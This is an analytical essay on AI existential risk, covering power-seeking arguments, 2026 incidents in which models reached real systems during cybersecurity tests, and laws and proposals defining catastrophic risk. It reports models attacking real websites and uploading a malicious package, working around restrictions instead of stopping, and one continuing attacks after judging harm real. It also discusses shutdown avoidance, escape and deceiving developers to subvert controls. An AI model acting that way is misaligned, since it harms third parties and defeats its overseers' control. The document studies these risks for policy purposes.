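R(s) is the reward for being in situation s now, and V*(s) is the total reward the system could collect from then on if it acted as well as possible. E is the average over the different rewards the system might have. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit. So a system has power if it could do well from where it is under many different goals.

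Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options usually give more power. For a simplified example, suppose a system must settle permanently in one of 100 situations, only one of which is being switched off. Across all the ways to shuffle the rewards among them, being switched off comes out best in just 1%, so staying on is better under most possible goals.

Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large set of harmless situations that a system can never leave once it enters. Suppose Dreamland replaces the off switch and contains 900 situations in which the system counts sheep. The best situation is then in Dreamland in about 90% of the shuffles. If counting possible goals predicts behaviour, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible system would more likely notice that all 900 situations are effectively the same. If so, the number of situations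 is a poor guide to what a system will do, and the original result is little evidence of whether it will resist being switched off.

Training does not pick goals at random either. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this preference is not a lucky accident just because there are many other crimes he could commit against her. Likewise, an AI system that learns from human writing and carefully chosen tasks need not end up with a goal typical of all possible goals. Even if a system did avoid shutdown, that would fall far short of taking power over humanity.

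### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's criticism of the mathematics is convincing, but the power-seeking argument can hold without the theorems. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. Thorstad asks for evidence of a much stronger claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. If developers run millions of copies of many models, even a rare fault could produce an attempt to seize power. But the faulty system would face human defenders and many AI systems that still worked properly, which makes it harder to argue that an attempt would lead to total loss of control.

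Defenders can also agree that training does not select goals at random, but argue that it favours dangerous behaviour. Developers reward models for finishing difficult tasks, and a model that finds ways around obstacles finishes more of them. Such a model might treat a safety restriction as another obstacle. Researchers can test this claim about training methods, and it does not depend on which actions would serve most imaginable goals.

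GPT-4o's answer about tumours is weaker evidence than Thorstad suggests. A person can explain why stealing is wrong and then steal, and a model's answer to a moral question may be just as poor a guide to what it does during a long task. Humanity could also lose control even if no system seeks power. In Hendrycks and Khoja's account of recursion, people hand the design of new AI to machines and stop supervising closely, so no state can control the result.

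Thorstad has shown that important arguments fail to establish their conclusion, but this does not show that AI will be safe. A reader persuaded by the paper might cut Carlsmith's 65% probability for power-seeking to 6.5%, which would lower his overall estimate to about 0.5%, or one in 200. Most governments would take a danger of that size seriously, although Thorstad could fairly ask what supports even the lower figure.

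### Models that acted on real systems

In 2026, evidence emerged about how models behave when nobody is asking them moral questions. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face by 30 July, when Anthropic said that some of its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

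Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stressed that none of the models had decided to break out. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, and they ran without the safeguards used in released products.

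That explanation covers much of what happened, but not all of it. Anthropic later altered one transcript to give the model, Claude Mythos 5, stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model accepted that real harm was now more likely, but it kept attacking. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not test for this gap between recognising a moral consideration and acting on it.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation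 of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

These incidents are evidence that capable models sometimes cross boundaries to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that models seek power. In the cases disclosed over the summer, Anthropic found that the models kept working on their assigned exercises, did not coordinate with other systems and did not hide what they had done. Some tried to stop. This behavior falls far short of what the RAND team thought an AI system would need to cause extinction. A model that copied itself to an outside computer to avoid being shut down would be far more worrying than one that attacked the wrong website during a hacking exercise.

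The incidents are more troubling as evidence about the developers. Anthropic ran attack exercises on a live connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner, and the model had no reliable way to detect that the connection was live. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during frontier training and says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, but someone must first notice a problem and give the order.

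## How laws have defined the danger

A developer has to tell the authorities about an incident only if it fits a definition in law, so a model could attack the wrong website, hurt nobody and teach its developer something important without the developer having to report it. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels have defined the danger by things that officials and courts can check, such as a model's abilities, the computing power used to train it, and the number of deaths or the dollar amount of damage. None of the main AI laws defines it as extinction or existential catastrophe. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 does define existential risk, as the potential for human extinction, but it directs federal agencies to assess such dangers and puts no duties on AI developers.

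### The wording compared

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted a weaker law, SB 53. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text of both, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, copies SB 53's definition almost word for word. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice to help companies comply with the Act, and it names four such risks.

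| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" | "Systemic risk" |
| Smallest harm that counts | "Mass casualties", with no number, or $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident" | "Significant impact on the Union market", with no number |
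| How the harm arises | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under "limited human oversight"; other grave harms "of comparable severity" | "Expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model with "no meaningful human oversight"; a model "evading the control" of its developer or user | Always CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, plus any others the company identifies |
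| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act exclude information available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". This is close to the idea of uplift, but the baseline does not shift as rival models improve, because a company cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's already gives the same advice.

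California's computing threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European Union's. A cluster that needs 29 days to reach it would pass the European figure in about three. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California has no such power, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside SB 53 even if it matches the best models, however dangerous it may be.

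### From a duty of care to a duty to report

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harm, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting.

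The first complaint has some merit, as the example of a protein-design model suggests, but SB 53 did not address it. The law, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, still covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The larger change was to developers' obligations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. SB 53 imposes no general duty of reasonable care and does not ban the release of a dangerous model.

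Legislators also changed the casualty threshold as they revised the bill. An earlier version set it at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Neither 50 nor 100 is a natural boundary between a bad accident and a catastrophe. A later analysis by the committee lists other concessions to the bill's opponents, including dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

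New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. According to City & State New York (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53, and legislative leaders won back some of what it removed. Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

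New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also excludes a fall in share value from property damage, since otherwise a minor fault could count as a billion-dollar catastrophe if share prices fell. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's cap is also $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

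### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on a model. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

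Companies would find such broad language hard to apply without further guidance. The Code therefore requires providers always to assess the four named risks and to look for others, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its examples of further risks include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and concentration of power. Several of these are harms that AI already causes, and the Code puts them in the same legal category as loss of control. The AI Act binds providers whether or not they sign the Code, but only signatories commit to its procedures.

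The Code also draws on the literature on existential risk. Its list of tendencies that might make a model dangerous includes misalignment with human intent, resistance to having its goals changed, "power-seeking" and collusion with other models. A company can comply without accepting the power-seeking argument, but it must consider whether its own model shows these tendencies.

### Three test cases

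The definitions differ most clearly when applied to specific hypothetical events, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a city's hospitals and kills 60 people, a model that copies itself to an outside server and does no measurable damage, or AI that slowly deprives voters of real control over their government.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
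| Cyberattack that kills 60 | Probably covered | Covered if the model acted without meaningful oversight | Covered if the attack is large and sophisticated |
| Escape without damage | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Usually not reportable | Covered as loss of control |
| Slow erosion of democracy | Probably not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

SB 1047 would have covered the cyberattack whether the model carried it out or gave a person precise instructions for it. Hospitals are presumably critical infrastructure, but a court would have had to decide whether 60 deaths were "mass casualties".

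SB 53 sets a numerical threshold but leaves a gap. The 60 deaths clear the threshold if a model runs the attack by itself, but they generally do not count if a criminal directs the model at every step, because the clause on expert-level assistance covers only CBRN weapons. This is strange, since the law's own findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers, and the evidence for misuse is strongest in software. The EU's Code avoids this gap by explicitly including attacks in which a model lowers the barriers for malicious people.

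On escaped models, by contrast, SB 1047 was broader than the laws that followed it. It treated the "escape of the model weights" as a safety incident if the escape demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. New York's original bill similarly required only "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a loss of control or an unauthorised transfer of a model's weights is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

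The one exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, even if nobody is hurt. The behaviour must have arisen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception may not cover a model that, without deceiving the developer, gets out through a connection somebody forgot to close, which is closer to what happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026.

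SB 53 does deal with escape in advance, by requiring large developers to explain how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, counts SB 53, the EU's Code and a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal among recent texts that require developers to assess and reduce threats from loss of control. The weakness is in what officials learn after a plan fails. If they hear only about escapes that injure people, they miss most of the warnings that could have prevented an injury.

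The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require a minimum level of damage. It also treats both disgruntled employees and models that transfer their own weights as insider threats.

In the third case, officials come to rely over ten years on AI systems to draft laws, allocate budgets and advise voters. Elections continue, but nobody in office understands the decisions well enough to reverse them. The case meets no part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because there is no single incident, death or loss of property. SB 1047's clause on comparable harms was limited to "public safety and security" and would have covered the case only on a very generous reading. American law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from catastrophic risk. A government that used AI to make itself impossible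 to remove, and changed the law as it went, would fit Bostrom's and Ord's idea of an existential catastrophe but not California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

European law comes closer. Recital 110, part of the introductory text of the European Union's AI Act, includes negative effects on democratic processes among systemic risks, and the Code's risk of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs. But the officials in this example chose convenient advice without being manipulated. Each company also assesses its own model, though the combined influence of twenty models may be dangerous even when no single one contributes much. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis raises this difficulty for any regulator who examines one product at a time.

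### What a casualty threshold leaves out

SB 53's threshold of 50 people includes extinction in one sense, since any event that killed everyone would exceed it. The threshold also lets legislators who consider extinction far-fetched vote with those who fear it. But the law classes both a disaster that barely exceeds the threshold and the end of humanity as catastrophic risks, and it imposes the same duties for each. Developers may set several tiers of danger in their frameworks, but they do not have to.

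SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk. A lawyer could plausibly argue that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is too unlikely to be material, even though it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A 1% chance of killing 60 people amounts to 0.6 expected deaths. If the lawyer's argument succeeded, the company would be responsible only for the second risk, which is about 13,000 times smaller in expectation.

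Casualty counts also do not measure whether a loss is permanent. Of these texts, only the EU's Code addresses permanence directly. It lists harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" as something that contributes to a systemic risk, but a risk can be systemic without it. The American laws rely mainly on reports and fines, which work only if a functioning government is still there to receive them. Reports and fines can help prevent a later disaster by exposing smaller ones, but they cannot remedy the later disaster if it happens.

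### The renamed safety institutes

Governments also narrowed their vocabulary outside legislation. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in late 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed them in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February. Its new brief emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and it gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

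Britain continued to work on loss of control after the institute was renamed. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. It also kept present harms such as fraud and abuse in its remit, though it dropped bias, so the change did not simply favour distant dangers over present ones.

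The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to work with companies on voluntary standards and to evaluate "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also gave the centre the competition-related tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation that it considered burdensome for American companies. Loss of control was not among the named examples, and the word "demonstrable" fits that danger poorly because nobody could safely demonstrate its worst form. Neither institute had the power to stop a release, before or after its renaming. In his veto message, Newsom had relied on the American institute to supply evidence for future rules, so its narrower remit may also limit the evidence available to state legislators.

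### Federal proposals in 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring developers to assess catastrophic risk before release. Executive Order 14110 had been revoked, and its successor set up voluntary reviews. Several groups had proposed stronger requirements, most of them using California's numerical thresholds as a starting point.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft used the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and would have fined developers up to $1 million a day. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override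 a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it, but welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of this framework as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) fills two gaps in SB 53. It adds cyber weapons to the clause on assistance, so a hospital attack directed by a person could count, as long as the model's help was not publicly available. It also makes any loss of control of a frontier model a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. The definition still excludes the slow erosion of democracy because the bill continues to require a single incident.

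The bill also makes the size of a disaster matter again, to some extent. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering both probability and magnitude. A small chance of killing everyone would therefore count far more than the same chance of killing 60 people. Two assessors could still reach opposite conclusions, because the benefits and the chance of extinction are both hard to estimate.

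Its computing threshold is harder to defend. The official in charge could raise the figure of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. Raising it would exempt companies whose models have become ordinary, but the threshold could not keep up with better algorithms, which need less computing for the same capability. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking site, adds that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as still in House committees in September.

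Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were considering letting the federal government block AI models before release. Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) relays an account of the talks from Senate aides and others close to them. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, allow companies to challenge a blocking order in federal court, and override state laws. Cruz described the work in terms of biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar insisted that government experts help test the models. The text was not public in mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could check how it defined catastrophe or whether it covered loss of control.

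Anthropic had its own proposal by October. Drawing on Politico's reporting, Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use. The department would have to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would harm more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

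Requiring that a danger be "imminent" protects companies from orders based on speculation, but the requirement is poorly suited to loss of control. A court can stop a company from releasing a model that it still holds, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent at that stage. Once the model has copied itself elsewhere, an order to the company may accomplish nothing.

The strictest of these proposals is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, written by Hamza Chaudhry and published on 4 December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. It would require independent safety testing before developers used or deployed certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous systems. Testing before use would cover models that a company runs only for its own staff, which a rule about public release would miss.

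All five remain proposals, and the midterm elections of November 2026 left little time to pass any of them. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of H.R. 9925 would have to introduce it again. The new version would probably keep the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, since two states, both House texts and Anthropic's draft already use them. Agreement on whether to override the states and who should run the tests seems much less likely in the near term. New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

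## Whether existential risk should shape policy

A 50-death threshold for the risks a company should report doesn't help a government decide how much to spend, or how much to forbid, to prevent a disaster that may never happen. People who want extinction risk near the top of the policy agenda usually argue from expected harm, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, while a 0.001% chance equals 80,000.

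Priorities therefore depend on the estimated risk and the period it covers. Spread over a century, the 1% chance equals 800,000 expected deaths a year, somewhat fewer than the 1.2 million people who die in road crashes. Spread over a decade, it equals eight million a year, about as many as tobacco kills. The 0.001% chance over a century equals 800 expected deaths a year, and few governments would reorganise an industry to prevent that many.

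A government also needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk and what benefits would be lost. Because AI is dual-use, restricting a capability also withholds its benefits. Suppose a restriction removes a tenth of the extinction risk but delays a medicine, leading to a million deaths it would have prevented. In a world of eight billion people, the restriction saves eight million expected lives if the chance of extinction is 1%, which justifies the delay, but only 8,000 if the chance is 0.001%, which does not.

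### How the answers change with the question

The most widely cited estimates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. All had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The team randomly gave respondents one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

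The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute had held a months-long tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses the results. More recently, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own.

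| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes it | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause it | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 3% |
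| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | By 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Some of the answers from 2023 are inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers asked about control gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Nobody saw both versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit to the general question should have lowered the estimate, but the median stayed at 5%.

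Ordinary people's answers can vary much more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw example odds of other unlikely events. A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a chance a million times smaller means 400.

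Survey results also depend on who answers. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions promoted the idea of an existential threat. About 15% of the researchers invited responded, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. Katja Grace replied to this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

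This is a good reply to the charge that alarmed researchers dominated the survey. But it doesn't show that the 5% means much, because people who have barely thought about a subject are poor authorities on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how different a self-selected group's answers can be. Before a Harvard event on AI existential risk, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question.

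Results differ again when the question is open-ended. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a University College London survey, asked researchers in the summer of 2024 which one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. The team counted worries about alignment and control, unspecified safety, advanced AI and disempowerment separately, and including them all brings the total to 12% at most.

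O'Donovan and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the 5% median, although they present it as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk. A researcher may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about the fake videos already circulating. The survey measured what comes to mind first, which is much more useful for understanding a profession than for ranking dangers. Its sample is also weaker. Only 4.3% of those invited were included in the analysis, and the 7.6% response rate given in the paper counts everyone who started the survey.

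The Delphi panel's figures look the most alarming and are the easiest to misread. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as before, and at about 12% if they took practical, affordable precautions. But a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, and a severe cyberattack might cause that much damage without killing anybody. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. They also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than their colleagues. Even if the panel is right, its figures can't be multiplied by eight billion lives to estimate expected deaths, because they include catastrophes that kill nobody.

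People who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe mostly agree about what is at stake. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can in principle settle these questions, but some of it may come only from such a failure.

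### Whether to use probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. Insurers use past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, and animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are too different to help. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies so much that in the tournament a high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters.

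A good record of forecasting elections is little evidence that someone can estimate existential risk, because a track record can't realistically show whether a forecaster habitually overstates rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better.

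They also object on political grounds, arguing that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess is not enough. They compare the expected-harm argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists outweighs everything else because the stakes are infinite. They want governments instead to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

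Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest at its last step. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that leaving development unrestricted is safe, yet they say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a respectable principle, but it is a moral choice about which mistake is worse and doesn't follow from their criticism of forecasting. AI Impacts makes the related point that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already rests on a guess about the future. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* defends such forecasts, arguing that they help policymakers most by identifying what might lead to catastrophe, and that the exact figures matter less. *Dark Speculation* accepts that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes, and recommends building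 detailed scenarios.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), from the Georgetown centre CSET, proposes a way to report ignorance openly. Its example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. One face in six is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this share, about 17%, Belief. Two faces are known to be blank, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six, or 67%. Someone who assumed that the hidden faces resembled the visible ones would say 33%. The gap between 17% and 67% comes from ignorance, which a single probability does not show.

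For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. The ordinary probability is C/(C + N). An expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety gives a probability of 25%, and so does one who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and 99.6% ignorant. A minister would want to know which of them gave the estimate. Lohn therefore recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the danger and how strong it is against.

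The method makes disagreements clearer, but it doesn't settle what a government should do. For the second expert, expected deaths could range from 8 million, if only the evidence in favour counts, to nearly 8 billion, if everything not ruled out does. Lohn acknowledges that high ignorance can produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures. The result also depends on the rule used to combine experts' answers. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and assign the rest of their belief to safety. Their joint Plausibility is about 4% under one rule and 32% under another.

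### Trading growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones weighed the benefits of AI against its danger in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of his calculation, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year it is used. Society chooses how many years to use AI, and both the growth and the danger end when it stops.

Let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c, and u′(c) the value of a little more consumption. Another year of AI brings a gain of g × c × u′(c), where g is the growth rate, and an expected loss of δ × u(c), where δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

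u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10, which is larger, so society should start. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they lose more by dying, so the left side rises until it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

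| | Extra consumption loses value slowly | Extra consumption loses value quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Years of AI use | 40 | 4.5 |
| Consumption at the end | 55 times today's | 1.6 times today's |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% |

The slow case uses a logarithmic measure of well-being, under which each doubling of income adds the same amount. This measure implies that people should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, which many would find absurd. The quick case seems closer to how people behave, since few rich people would play Russian roulette for a larger fortune. In both cases, if the yearly chance of extinction were 2%, the right side would be 5 and society should never start.

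Jones also shows that medical advances from AI change the result. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year, and AI would halve that risk by curing diseases but add a 0.3% chance of extinction. The person's total risk would fall from 1% to about 0.8%, so someone who cares only about survival should accept this trade-off. Someone who also cares about later generations might refuse, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

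These results are only as reliable as the estimate of δ, and nobody knows its true value. The model still shows what the choice depends on. It also shows the value of making AI safer, since halving δ doubles the right side of the inequality and lets society keep the benefits for longer. Slowing development to allow time for safety research could therefore be worthwhile even for someone who mainly wants the growth.

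### Stopping before superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger is far too high for any such bargain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose precisely which goals emerge, and that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have the reason and ability to remove people. They want an international ban, with supervision of even small groups of advanced chips, an end to research that makes training cheaper, and force as a last resort against states that refuse.

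A much broader group, including Hinton and Bengio, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

A ban on superintelligence has an advantage over most restrictions on dual-use technology because, in principle, it would sacrifice relatively few benefits. People could still use today's models, along with specialised systems for designing drugs or forecasting the weather.

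Nobody can identify a superintelligence before someone has built it, so enforcing a ban would require limits on computing power, which would also hinder civilian research. The supervision could also continue after it was no longer needed. Someone nearly certain of extinction would accept these drawbacks, but someone who gives the power-seeking argument a 5% probability, as Carlsmith first did, could reasonably ask for evidence that the ban itself would not go badly wrong.

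### Limits agreed among companies

Companies could slow AI development sooner than governments could write a treaty. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI development and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could discuss safety. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

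An agreement needs a measure that rivals can share. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and if the probability were one in two, the perplexity would be 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum that no company could go below without showing adequate safeguards.

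Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and may teach it to treat safety restrictions as obstacles.

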